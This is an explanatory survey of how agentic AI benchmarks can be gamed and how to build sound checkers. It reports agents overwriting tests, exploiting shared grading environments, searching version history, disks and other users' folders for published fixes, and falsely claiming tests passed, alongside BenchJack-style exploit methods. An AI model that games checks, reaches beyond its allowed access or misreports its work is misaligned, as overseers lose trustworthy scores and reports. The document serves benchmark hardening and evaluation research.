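Zhu and colleagues turned their two validity conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how developers report results. They applied it to ten benchmarks, which they chose mostly because leading AI companies used them. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. They then measured how much some of the flaws distorted scores.

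| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Leaving the database unchanged counts as success on some tasks | An agent that does nothing passes 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without doing any task |
| KernelBench | Random inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and a language model judge that accepts wrong answers | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
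| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

In τ-bench, an agent serves customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow the company's rules. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The checker passes the agent on these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returns nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o.

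KernelBench compares GPU kernels with a correct implementation on random inputs, but this check can pass a kernel that skips the computation. One task computes the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that sum to 1. The mean is always 1/n, so a kernel can pass by returning 1/n without reading the input values.

A very small gap in a test can let a faulty patch pass. In one SWE-bench task, a plotting library fits a curve to pairs of x and y values and should skip incomplete pairs. The test deletes x and y from the same five rows. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from x and y separately, which works in the test. But if a row is missing only x, the two lists have different lengths and the program stops with an error.

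Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known weaknesses, and reduced its overestimate of success by 33 percentage points. Most of the error came from a check that looked for a certain command in the database log, whether or not the database had executed it. The researchers noticed another flaw because agents always succeeded at one kind of attack, which was supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The agents could contact that server themselves, and preventing this lowered success rates by 10%.

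### Passing without attempting a task

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in benchmarks by attacking them. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through three stages. First, the agent maps the benchmark's code, including every point where data from the agent under test reaches the checker. It then searches for eight classes of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and improves it until the score stops rising. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure, can't change anything before the run starts, and may use only the information and actions available to an agent during a run.

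BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, its exploit worked on only some of the tasks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in total. The last column below counts the benchmarks in which each class of flaw was a main cause of the successful exploit.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the checker share an environment | 4 |
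| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| Running the agent's data as code | The checker executes text that the agent wrote | 2 |
| Manipulable judge | The agent's text can act as instructions to a language model that grades it | 0 |
| Weak text matching | An answer passes if it merely contains the right words | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some paths through the checker award credit without checking the work | 1 |
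| Trusting untrusted output | The checker believes results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | 0 |

The counts add up to 14 because four of the benchmarks had two main flaws. Most of the 219 flaws affect either a single task or every task in the benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score meaningless.

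Both teams examined SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench, OSWorld and WebArena. Zhu and colleagues had recorded no vulnerabilities in the implementation of the first three, but BenchJack broke all three. MLE-bench even has the highest overall score of the ten benchmarks on the project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, at 94.1 out of 100. Checking a benchmark against a list of questions is evidently a weaker test than trying to cheat on it. Wang and colleagues also wrote a list, the Agent-Eval Checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, but it includes an attack on the whole evaluation.

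BenchJack designs its exploits with access to the benchmark's source code, so its results, like those of Terminal Wrench, don't show how often agents cheat. The results matter more as agents improve, because more capable agents are more likely to find the same exploits without help.

### Which benchmarks could be repaired

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, using BenchJack's exploit and its list of flaws. Almost every repair stopped the original exploit. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among those that remained highly exploitable. The researchers repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four that had improved. After three rounds, BenchJack could cheat on less than 10% of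 tasks, and on none in WebArena and OSWorld.

The researchers attribute the difference to the original designs. If the agent's code and the checker run in the same process, each patch blocks one way to interfere with the checker but leaves others open. They argue that the four benchmarks that improved already had strong isolation, deterministic scoring and results in a fixed format. The evidence for this is mixed, since they list isolation failure as a main flaw of SWE-bench Pro in their own table, and WebArena uses a language model as a judge for some tasks. Still, separating the agent from the checker at the start is much easier than adding the separation later.

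A score of 0% means that BenchJack found no further exploit, but a different attacker might find one. A repair can also make a checker too strict, so the evaluator should confirm after each round that correct solutions still pass.

### Tests that reject correct work

BenchJack looks only for undeserved passes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined failures. It took the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests require implementation details that the description doesn't mention. In 26, the tests check functions that the description leaves out. The other seven have various faults.

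Wang and colleagues describe this finding as showing that incorrect solutions could pass the tests. OpenAI reports the opposite problem on its own page, that the tests reject correct solutions.

One of the 26 comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The maintainers had fixed three bugs in a function at once and written tests for all three, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

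The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed. If the remaining 362 problems had no flaws, the overall share would be 16.4%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, at least one of them partly from memory. The tests for that problem require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

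OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which it published as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while reviews by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

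This audit covered overly strict tests, incomplete instructions, misleading instructions, and tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered insufficient checking the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found it in only 4.1%. Weak tests may be harder to notice than strict ones because they let faulty solutions pass.

By the engineers' count, about a quarter of the tasks are broken for reasons other than weak tests. If no agent could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. Some agents must therefore have passed broken tasks by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

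The errors auditors find depend partly on which results they examine. OpenAI's first audit examined problems that a model often failed, so it was bound to find mostly false rejects, while *TESTJACK* examined only passing work and could find only false accepts. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild old software, reports 28 faults that its developers found in their own checkers, of which 24 caused false rejects and 2 caused false accepts. The developers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

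*Veritas* (2026), a paper on a system that generates checkers, audits 82 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, each with its own deterministic checker. In 27 tasks, the checker accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. One checker accepted a medical analysis in which random numbers had replaced the patients' survival times. Another was supposed to penalise agents for naming the wrong genes, but it calculated precision over the right genes only, so wrong ones did not lower the score.

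### From the instruction to a clean grading environment

Building a checker starts with a written description of the required end state, which should list what must be true after correct work, what may vary and what must stay the same. The evaluator then confirms that the instruction supports every condition in the checker, as it must for every held-out test. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, a guideline based on reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) writes that work that meets the instruction should be certain to pass the tests. He advises keeping instructions short, partly because each added detail is one more thing the tests may fail to check.

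If several end states are correct, the checker has to accept all of them. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, has a question about the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns only one. A checker that compares the output with a single stored answer then rejects one of these queries. The evaluator can rewrite the question, remove the tie from the data or accept both answers.

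To prepare the grading environment after the run ends, the evaluator stops all the agent's processes and copies out only the work the task asked for, which in the invoicing task is the program's source files. The evaluator then puts this work into a fresh copy of the original project, with its original tests, libraries and settings. Bercovich recommends this whenever an agent adds a feature to a larger application, since otherwise an unrelated change may make the work pass.

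This method can itself cause false rejects. Suppose an agent solves the invoicing task with a decimal arithmetic library it installed. The fresh copy lacks that library, so a correct program crashes. The evaluator therefore has to state in the instruction which files count and whether the agent may add libraries. If it may, the agent can submit a list of the libraries it needs, and the evaluator can install them from a fixed collection of approved packages.

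Wang and colleagues recommend that agents not normally have administrator rights. Bercovich prefers to grant unrestricted access, because having to work around permissions makes the task harder for uninteresting reasons. The disagreement matters less when grading happens in a separate environment, because changes the agent makes to its own machine don't affect anything the checker uses. The evaluator still has to keep answers off the agent's machine and limit its access to the internet and other systems.

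### Treating the work as untrusted data

The designer of a checker should assume that the agent could have written anything in the files the checker receives. Wang and colleagues suggest asking of each input, "what if the agent controlled this?" A results file might be missing, enormous or in the wrong format, and it might contain a claim that all tests passed. The checker should read the file with a strict parser, reject anything outside the expected format and never execute it as code.

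Testing the agent's invoicing program requires running it, so the evaluator needs to keep it separate from the checker. The program runs in a closed container without the expected totals. The checker runs outside, sends in an invoice and receives short text such as "44.98", which it converts to a number and compares with the correct total. The program can therefore affect the verdict only through the number it returns.

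Ordinary unit tests load the agent's code into the same process as the test, where that code can interfere with the comparison. This is convenient when developers trust the code, and benchmarks that reuse a project's own tests have the same setup. An evaluator can often keep the test inputs and expected values but call the program from a separate process through a small wrapper.

If the agent's program crashes or returns something unreadable during grading, the agent has failed the task. If the checker itself crashes, the evaluator should record an error, find the cause and grade the saved work again. MLE-bench turned any error during scoring into a missing score, which later code did not count as a failure. Runs with scoring errors should also stay in the total, because otherwise an agent could improve its average by crashing the checker on tasks it can't solve.

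### Outcomes, side effects and tolerances

A checker should test what the work does, not how the agent did it. Bercovich has reviewed tasks whose tests checked for a particular software library that the instruction never mentioned. In another task, the agent had to set file permissions so that only certain users could perform certain operations. Some tests tried the operations as different users, which is the right approach. Others inspected the permission settings directly and might have rejected a different combination with the same effect.

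Sometimes a task requires a particular method, as with the reusable library in *Building to the Test*. The instruction then has to state the method, and the checker can test for it through its consequences. Whether a wasteful or careless process should lower the score is a separate question about how to weight the score's parts.

The checker also has to verify that nothing else changed. Zhu and colleagues criticise OSWorld and WebArena for examining only the parts of the environment that a task is meant to change. An agent that books the right flight and also cancels another passenger's would pass such a check. For a database, the simplest method is to build the complete expected state and compare every table against it. For a code project, regression tests catch some unintended changes, and a list of changed files can reveal edits outside the permitted area.

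Tasks whose correct outcome is no change need extra care, as τ-bench shows. One solution is to require evidence of the decision, such as a recorded refusal with the correct reason. Another is to pair each forbidden request with an almost identical permitted one and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing then fails every pair, as does one that grants every request.

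Numerical results need a tolerance, the largest difference from the expected value that still passes. For the invoicing task it should be zero, because a tolerance of one cent would accept the program that rounds each line before adding and returns 2.82 instead of 2.81. The checker should also use decimal arithmetic, since binary floating-point numbers can't represent most amounts of money exactly.

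Even correct methods for a scientific calculation give slightly different results, so a checker needs a tolerance. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes thresholds that no solution could reach. The developers fixed this by solving every case the way the specification tells the agent to and recording the error they obtained. An evaluator can also measure the errors of known wrong methods. If correct methods have errors of up to 0.003 and the best wrong method has an error of 0.05, a tolerance of 0.01 separates them.

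If the two ranges overlap, no tolerance will work and the evaluator has to find another measurement. Bercovich had this problem with a task that trains a model to represent words as lists of numbers. A standard test of such models calculates "queen − woman + man" and looks for "king" among the closest words. In 25 runs of the task, the rank of "king" varied from 1 to 40, so requiring a place in the top ten would have rejected some of these runs. He considered other properties of the trained model, but was never satisfied with the test.

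### Making the verdict repeatable

The same work can get different verdicts if the grading environment changes. The evaluator should fix the versions of the operating system, the programming language and all libraries, as well as the random seeds, the time zone and the date that the program sees. The checker should use saved copies of any external data. In the invoicing task, each invoice includes the exchange rates, so a change in the market can't alter the correct total.

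Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and the checker identifies parts of each page by their names in the page's code. After the sites changed, 13 of the 46 browser tasks no longer worked. Time limits can also make results vary. SWE-Lancer's tests have fixed time limits, so a correct program can fail because the machine is running slowly.

Small random failures add up when every test has to pass. If each of 100 tests fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, a correct program will fail the suite about 9.5% of the time:

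1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

The evaluator can look for such failures by grading the reference solution repeatedly. Twenty gradings have an 86% chance of revealing this one. Rerunning only the failures until they pass would be a poor remedy, because it also gives wrong programs more chances to pass.

### A checker for a database

Suppose an agent has access to a company's billing database and receives this instruction: "Customer 88 was billed twice for the same delivery. Mark the later invoice as credited and issue one credit note for its full amount. Change nothing else." The evaluator knows that the later invoice is number 5012, for 145.00 euros. The checker receives copies of the database from before and after the run.

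```
function grade(start_copy, submitted_copy):
    before = read_rows(start_copy)
    after  = read_rows(submitted_copy)      # read as data; execute nothing
    if after is unreadable or structure(after) ≠ structure(before):
        return FAIL

    new_notes = credit notes in after whose id is not in before
    if count(new_notes) ≠ 1: return FAIL
    note = new_notes[0]
    if note.customer ≠ 88 or note.invoice ≠ 5012: return FAIL
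    if note.currency ≠ "EUR" or note.amount ≠ decimal("145.00"): return FAIL

    expected = copy(before)
    expected.invoices[5012].status = "credited"
    expected.credit_notes.add(note)
    for each table except activity_log:
        if after[table] ≠ expected[table],
           ignoring row order and the column "updated_at":
            return FAIL

    if any row of before.activity_log is missing from after.activity_log:
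        return FAIL
    return PASS
```

The first block rejects damaged files and changes to the database's structure. The second finds the new credit note by its content, because the database assigns the ID and a correct solution can't control it. The third builds the complete expected state and compares it with the actual one, which catches any change not specified in the instruction.

The activity log is an exception because the billing software adds entries to it whenever someone works. If the checker ignored the log altogether, an agent could erase its traces, so the checker allows new entries but requires all the old ones to remain. Every such exception needs a reason, since it creates a place where the checker can't detect damage.

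The checker's verdict doesn't depend on whether the agent used the billing software or database commands, or on the order of the two changes. The checker gives no partial credit. An evaluator who wants to know where agents fail can record which condition the work failed without changing the verdict.

### The acceptance test

Before using a checker on agents, the evaluator should run it on submissions whose verdict is already known, including at least two correct ones. The reference solution can be one of these, but it often shares the checker's assumptions because the same person wrote both.

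*VerifierBench* (2026) examines checkers written by agents. In all 36 configurations it covers, the checkers were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejects in the records it analyses came from checkers that rejected every submission for their task. Some agents had tested their checkers, but only on solutions that met the unjustified conditions those checkers imposed. The second correct solution should therefore come from someone who has seen the instruction but neither the checker nor the reference solution.

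The reference solution needs checking too. Bercovich warns against solutions that jump straight to the answer, because they may rely on something that only the task's author knows. A fair solution first runs commands that would reveal the problem to an agent. In the billing task, the solution should search for the two invoices with the same delivery rather than start with invoice 5012.

The wrong submissions should include an empty one, a hard-coded one and several partial ones. To test hard-coding, the evaluator can create versions of the database with different customers and amounts, then submit a result with values from the wrong version. In the invented results below, an early checker looked up credit note 901, compared its contents and checked the status of invoice 5012, but did nothing else.

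| Submission | Correct verdict | Early version | Checker above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution, which creates credit note 901 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Second correct solution, which deletes a draft and creates note 902 | Pass | Fail (false reject) | Pass |
| Empty: no changes | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hard-coded: customer and amount from another version | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Partial: new status but no credit note | Fail | Fail | Fail |
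| Partial: credit note but old status | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Credit note for 144.99 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Correct credit note, plus a duplicate | Fail | Pass (false accept) | Fail |
| Correct changes, but another invoice deleted | Fail | Pass (false accept) | Fail |

The evaluator can then count the errors separately:

| Checker | False rejects, out of 2 correct submissions | False accepts, out of 7 wrong submissions |
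|---|---|---|
| Early version | 1 | 2 |
| Checker above | 0 | 0 |

A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between the two columns. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), two language models used as checkers had similar scores on a combined measure of accuracy, but one wrongly rejected about 45 more criteria each time it graded the set. An evaluator may tolerate false accepts, which reward bad work, more easily than false rejects, which hide good work, or the reverse.

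*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, publishes such a table for its own checkers. They accepted all 96 reference solutions in a random sample, though only after review and repair, and all 85 alternative solutions to tasks with more than one valid answer. They rejected all 21 empty submissions. Before running the checkers, the task authors had decided which submissions should pass, and a second person had reviewed those labels. Labeling first matters because it's tempting to decide afterwards that a surprising verdict was right.

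Writing wrong submissions by hand is slow, and the evaluator may miss the same errors as the checker. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, adds mutation testing. A program makes small changes to work that has passed, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and the checker should reject the result. Some changes don't affect behaviour, so a person has to examine those that the checker accepts. *TeamBench* also flags tasks on which every model gets the same result. Only 57 tasks, 63.3% of those on its leaderboard, met its requirements.

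Disagreement with agents can also reveal an error. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends investigating whenever several separately written programs agree with each other but not with the expected answer. The programs may all contain the same mistake, but the expected answer or the instruction is often wrong.

### Asking an agent to cheat

The acceptance test covers only the errors that someone thought of. Bercovich therefore suggests trial runs that instruct an agent to pass the task by cheating. The evaluator reads the trajectories and repairs any task on which the agent succeeds. Bercovich has automated these runs for all new tasks proposed for Terminal-Bench, and this work also led to the Terminal Wrench dataset. He considers the runs necessary even if current models behave honestly, because a benchmark loses its credibility once people learn that an agent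 can cheat on it.

The agent should have the same tools and access as the agents under test. A separate BenchJack-style attack with access to the source code will find more flaws, including some that an ordinary agent would be unlikely to discover. Flaws that an agent can exploit without the source code are more urgent, but the evaluator should also fix those that require it, particularly before publishing the code.

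Bercovich also proposes showing the agent the names and inputs of the test functions to see whether it does better than expected. A large improvement could mean that the tests are easy to cheat on, or that the original instruction left out something the tests require. The task needs work in both cases, but reading the trajectories is the only way to tell which problem it has.

The evaluator keeps each successful cheat as another seeded wrong submission and reruns it whenever the checker changes. A failed attempt to cheat is weaker evidence, because more trials or a more capable agent might still succeed.

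Language models can also search for flaws by reading the checker's code, but they raise many false alarms. In the *Veritas* audit, one model looked for defects and another tried to refute each finding. Only 158 of the 715 findings that cited real code survived this review. Where possible, the system then turned the surviving claims into submissions and ran them through the real checker, so the result no longer depended on a model's judgment.

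### Estimating errors on real submissions

A checker that rejects all seven seeded wrong solutions in an acceptance test may still accept many of the wrong solutions that agents write, so the test's counts can't be used as the checker's error rates. To estimate those rates, the evaluator has to have people review random samples of both the work that passed and the work that failed.

The reviewers should not know the checker's verdict. *TeamBench* tested this with three language models as reviewers of 285 runs. Their agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when they could see the verdict and 0.07 when they could not. The reviewers who saw the verdict had mostly been following it. People may be less easily influenced, but hiding the verdict takes no extra work. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had the engineers form their own judgement before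 they consulted the automatic analysis.

Suppose the checker passes a share p of all submissions. The reviewers find that a share a of the passes are wrong and a share b of the failures are correct. The corrected success rate is

p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b.

If the checker passes 60% of submissions, and the reviewers find 3 wrong ones among 50 passes and 8 correct ones among 50 failures, the corrected rate is

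0.60 × 0.94 + 0.40 × 0.16 = 0.628.

The checker misjudged 10% of the submissions, but the original score was only about 3 points too low because the false accepts and false rejects largely cancelled out. They might not cancel out for another agent, such as one that cheats more often, so the evaluator can't apply one agent's correction to another. The sample is also small, and the review alone adds a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction.

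Zhu and colleagues give a simpler formula, e + (1 − 2e)p, for the case where the same share e of passes and failures is wrong. In a model report for BIRD, they set e to 11.65%, the share of reference queries that reviewers found to be incorrect. With a measured success rate of 60%, the formula gives 57.7%. It assumes that an incorrect reference always reverses the verdict. This is a strong assumption, because an agent's wrong query can differ from a wrong reference and still correctly fail. Reviewing the submissions themselves takes more work but avoids this assumption.

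## What recorded runs show about how agents pass

A trajectory can show whether an agent wrote its repair of the invoicing program or downloaded it. It can also show that the agent searched for a published fix and found none, that it reached a correct patch after many near-identical attempts, or that it claimed in its closing message to have run tests when it hadn't. Trajectories also help to explain low scores. In *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK's AI Security Institute points out that a pass rate alone can't show whether more work on the agent would let the same model solve more tasks.

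### Agents that search for the fix

*Shortcutting the Fix* audits three open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on the 113 DeepSWE tasks and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Each model attempted every task three times in each of four conditions: with or without internet access, and with or without a passage about originality added to the standard instructions. The researchers had removed later commits from each project's version history, so an agent could get a published fix only from the internet or from memory.

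Three language models then read every trajectory, and a majority vote decided whether the agent had tried a shortcut and whether it had worked. The judges looked for four types:

- getting the project's later code or discussions from the internet
- searching the local version history for later commits
- writing code from memory of the published version
- anything else, such as searching the disk for a newer copy of the project

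With internet access and the standard instructions, the agents tried at least one of these in 60.7% to 90.1% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cutting off the internet barely changed the share of runs with an attempt, but far fewer attempts succeeded. For Qwen, the share of runs with a successful attempt fell from 79.2% to 34.0%, and nearly all of the remaining successes came from memory. Searches of the local history never succeeded.

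The added passage told agents to write their own solution from the repository as it stood. It listed the forbidden sources, including memory, and warned that the evaluators would discard any solution that relied on them. Attempts fell to between 9.4% and 14.2% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, and to between 0.9% and 10.3% on DeepSWE. Part of this drop may be a change only in what agents wrote, because the judges recognise recall from the agent's written reasoning, and an agent that isn't allowed to use its memory has a reason not to mention it. Attempts to reach the project's code online fell to 0.3% of runs or less. This drop is more convincing because a download leaves a trace in the log whatever the agent writes.

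Gui studied agents in an environment that offered even less to find. The 20 tasks came from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Agents could read files but not change them, had no internet access and worked on repositories without later commits. Eight models and a baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, attempted each task three times. Gui sorted their searches into three levels of severity: using ordinary version-control commands to look for later commits, examining the version-control system's raw storage, and searching the rest of the machine.

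Nearly every model tried to find the answer. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the eight models did something Gui classed as an attempt. The two exceptions, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file type to a list, were very simple. The baseline matched one of the patterns on only one task, and that match was probably a false alarm.

In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a timing bug in Linux. It reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository as it was before the fix, and that the fix might still be in the copy. It searched the version history, tested the internet connection and looked on the disk for another copy of the Linux source. It found nothing and settled on its own plan. In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that FFmpeg's developers had published a fix and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out a fix from the code.

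Gui concludes that difficulty triggers these searches, but measures difficulty by how much an agent's results vary between runs. This variation is greatest for tasks that agents sometimes solve and zero for tasks they always fail. So the finding applies to tasks at the edge of the agents' ability, which aren't necessarily the hardest. Gui also argues that the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible, but the trajectories can't show where the habit came from.

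The two studies define shortcuts differently. *Shortcutting the Fix* counts both recall and running the routine command that lists the commits on every branch as shortcuts, while Gui treats both as honest work. Their shortcut rates therefore aren't comparable, and any published rate should come with its counting rules.

Other evaluators have found the same behaviour. Gui cites a 2026 analysis by Naman Jain of Cursor, a code editor company, in which one frontier model found the existing fix instead of deriving one in most of its successful runs. Its score fell substantially when the evaluators blocked the version history and the web. CAISI found its cases of cheating by using a language model to search the logs of past evaluations, and according to NIST, people confirmed each successful case that it reported. The evaluations used different models and numbers of runs, so the logs can't be used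 to rank models by how often they cheat.

### Attempt, success and effect on the score

An agent attempts a shortcut when it acts to obtain the answer or interfere with the check. The attempt succeeds if the agent gets something it can use. The shortcut affects the verdict only if the agent would have failed without it. A single trajectory can't show that, so the evaluator has to run the agent again without the shortcut.

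*Shortcutting the Fix* has the data for such a comparison. These are the results on SWE-bench Multilingual with internet access. The first four columns of figures are for the standard instructions.

| Model | Attempted a shortcut | Shortcut succeeded | Shortcut succeeded and work passed | Pass rate | Pass rate with the originality passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% | 43.8% | 35.7% | 80.6% | 73.4% |
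| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% | 71.2% | 63.9% | 87.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% | 79.2% | 72.1% | 89.6% | 76.9% |

Qwen passed using a shortcut in 72.1% of runs. If it had needed the shortcut every time, its pass rate without shortcuts would have been about 17.5%. Its pass rate with the originality passage was 76.9%, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks by itself. For all three models, the pass rate fell by only about a fifth of the share in the fourth column. Blocking the internet under the standard instructions gives similar estimates, with pass rates of 71.2%, 75.1% and 76.9%. Neither comparison removes the model's memory, so both are better evidence about downloaded fixes than about remembered ones.

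On DeepSWE, the agents attempted shortcuts in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs with internet access, but at most 7.7% of runs passed with the help of a shortcut. The originality passage changed the pass rate by between −5.6 and +4.7 points, with no consistent direction. Judging the scores by the attempt rates alone would lead a reader to distrust them far too much, but the scores don't show that the agents looked for answers in most of these runs.

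Failed attempts still matter for safety. Gui notes that the searches that were blocked in the test environment would reach private files, other repositories and passwords on a developer's own computer.

### Passes that came from poor work

An agent can also pass honestly but by a poor process. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied this with runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified. Their method needs at least five passing runs per task, which left 47 tasks, with 1,136 passing and 679 failing runs in total.

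A program labels each step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It then merges five passing runs of the same task into a map, in which shared steps form a common path and different solutions form separate branches. The map excludes the run being assessed. That run's quality score depends on how much of the map it covers, whether its steps come in a sensible order and how closely its sequence of stages resembles those in the map.

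Sahoo and colleagues call passing runs that scored below 47 out of 100 "Lucky Passes". They found 122, or 10.7% of all passing runs.

| Type of low-scoring pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Apparently incomplete fix | 41 |
| Short fix without any check | 19 |
| Valid approach that differs from the map | 15 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The 15 runs that took a different but valid approach aren't poor work, and excluding them lowers the rate to 9.4%. Only 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's passes had low scores, compared with 23.2% of GPT-4.1's. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate but produced 17 of the 19 short fixes without a check.

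"Lucky" is a misleading name for some of these runs. In one, GPT-4.1 made the right one-line change at step 6 and ran the tests successfully at step 43. It then wasted steps reading the same folders until step 100, and used 2.6 million tokens in total. To find out whether a pass was lucky, an evaluator can run the agent on the same task several more times and see how often it passes.

The 41 apparently incomplete fixes need a separate test too. Sahoo and colleagues infer that these fixes are incomplete from how few steps they share with the map, and conclude that the official tests missed the gaps. Low overlap could also mean that the agent found a shorter route. Writing new tests for each submission, as in *TESTJACK*, would show which of these patches are wrong.

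Two of the paper's examples are low-scoring passes on the same bug in Requests, a Python library for web requests. According to the paper, one agent only wrote a script that reproduced the bug, and the other read and searched files for 34 steps without editing anything. The tests for a SWE-bench task should fail on unrepaired code, so either the labels omit an edit or the verdict was wrong. Reading such contradictory runs is an easy way to find faults in both the log and the checker.

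### Computing trajectory health from a log

An evaluator can compute several signs of trajectory health without a map of other runs, as long as the log records every action, whether it succeeded, which files it changed, and which files or addresses it tried to reach. Here is an invented run on the invoicing task.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invoice program | Succeeds |
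| 2 | Run the visible tests | Invoices A and B fail |
| 3 | Add currency conversion | Program changed |
| 4 | Run the visible tests | Crash: no rate from pounds to pounds |
| 5 | Run the visible tests | Same crash |
| 6 | Run the visible tests | Same crash |
| 7 | Search another user's folder for a copy of the program | Access denied |
| 8 | Use a rate of 1 when the currencies match | Program changed |
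| 9 | Run the visible tests | All pass |
| 10 | Move the rounding to the end | Program changed |
| 11 | Submit, reporting that all tests pass and only the program changed | Run ends |

Suppose the work passes. The verdict is then the same as for a flawless run, but the log gives a fuller account.

| Sign | How to compute it | Value in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failing actions | Count repeats of a failed action with no relevant change in between | 2 (steps 5 and 6) |
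| Recovery after errors | For each check that fails, count the steps until it passes | 7 steps (from 2 to 9) |
| Edits to protected files | Compare every write with a list of protected files | 0 |
| Access outside the task | Compare every file and address with a list of permitted ones, and record whether access succeeded | 1 attempt, 0 successes |
| Checking before submission | Look for a relevant check after the last edit | None |
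| Agreement between report and record | Look up each claim from the closing message in the log | 1 claim supported, 1 unsupported |

The agent's claim that all tests pass is unsupported. They passed at step 9, but the agent then changed the program again and didn't rerun them. The claim may still be true, which the evaluator can check by running the visible tests on the submitted program. If any fail, the agent's report was false, though the agent may not have known.

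Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so the rules for detecting it need care. An agent may repeat a command because it is waiting for a server to start or investigating an intermittent fault. Retries are also about as common in passing runs as in failing ones. Sahoo and colleagues found retries without a meaningful change in 46.0% of passing runs and 44.9% of failing ones. When such retries occurred in passing runs, they wasted an average of 11.4 steps in the low-scoring runs and 2.7 in the best ones. The length of a streak may therefore be more informative than whether one occurs, though part of the difference arises because the quality score penalises retries.

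Evaluators should report recovery alongside the number of checks the agent ran, because an agent that never runs a test has no recorded failures. If a failed check never passes again, they should report it as an unrecovered error rather than drop it from the average. An agent could also "recover" by deleting the failing test, so a recovery counts only if the check is unchanged.

Evaluators have to count edits to protected files from the logged writes, since agents sometimes undo such edits. The protected list should include the tests and anything that influences them, such as their configuration.

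Access outside the task is the sign most likely to produce false alarms. One of Gui's tasks was to repair a configuration script that failed to link FFmpeg to a video library. An agent can hardly do this without checking which packages are on the machine, but the detector classed such checks as a search for the answer and gave them its highest severity level. All eight models and the baseline triggered it on this task. Gui accepts that the checks were ordinary engineering. The same could be true of another task in the set, in which the agent must correct the dependencies of a Linux package.

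Using the same list of permitted actions for every task is therefore too crude. The evaluator can draw up a separate list for each task, then test it on the steps of the reference solution and on a few runs that people have confirmed are honest. If the detector flags any of these, the list needs to change.

The reported rate of missing verification also depends on what counts as checking. Sahoo and colleagues report missing verification as a fault in 94.3% of low-scoring passes, but their breakdown by type shows that only 57 of the 122 runs (47%) contained no checking step. The other flagged runs must have fallen short in another way, perhaps by checking too little. A clearer measure is whether a relevant test ran after the last edit. A test is relevant if it runs the changed code, so printing the edited file doesn't count.

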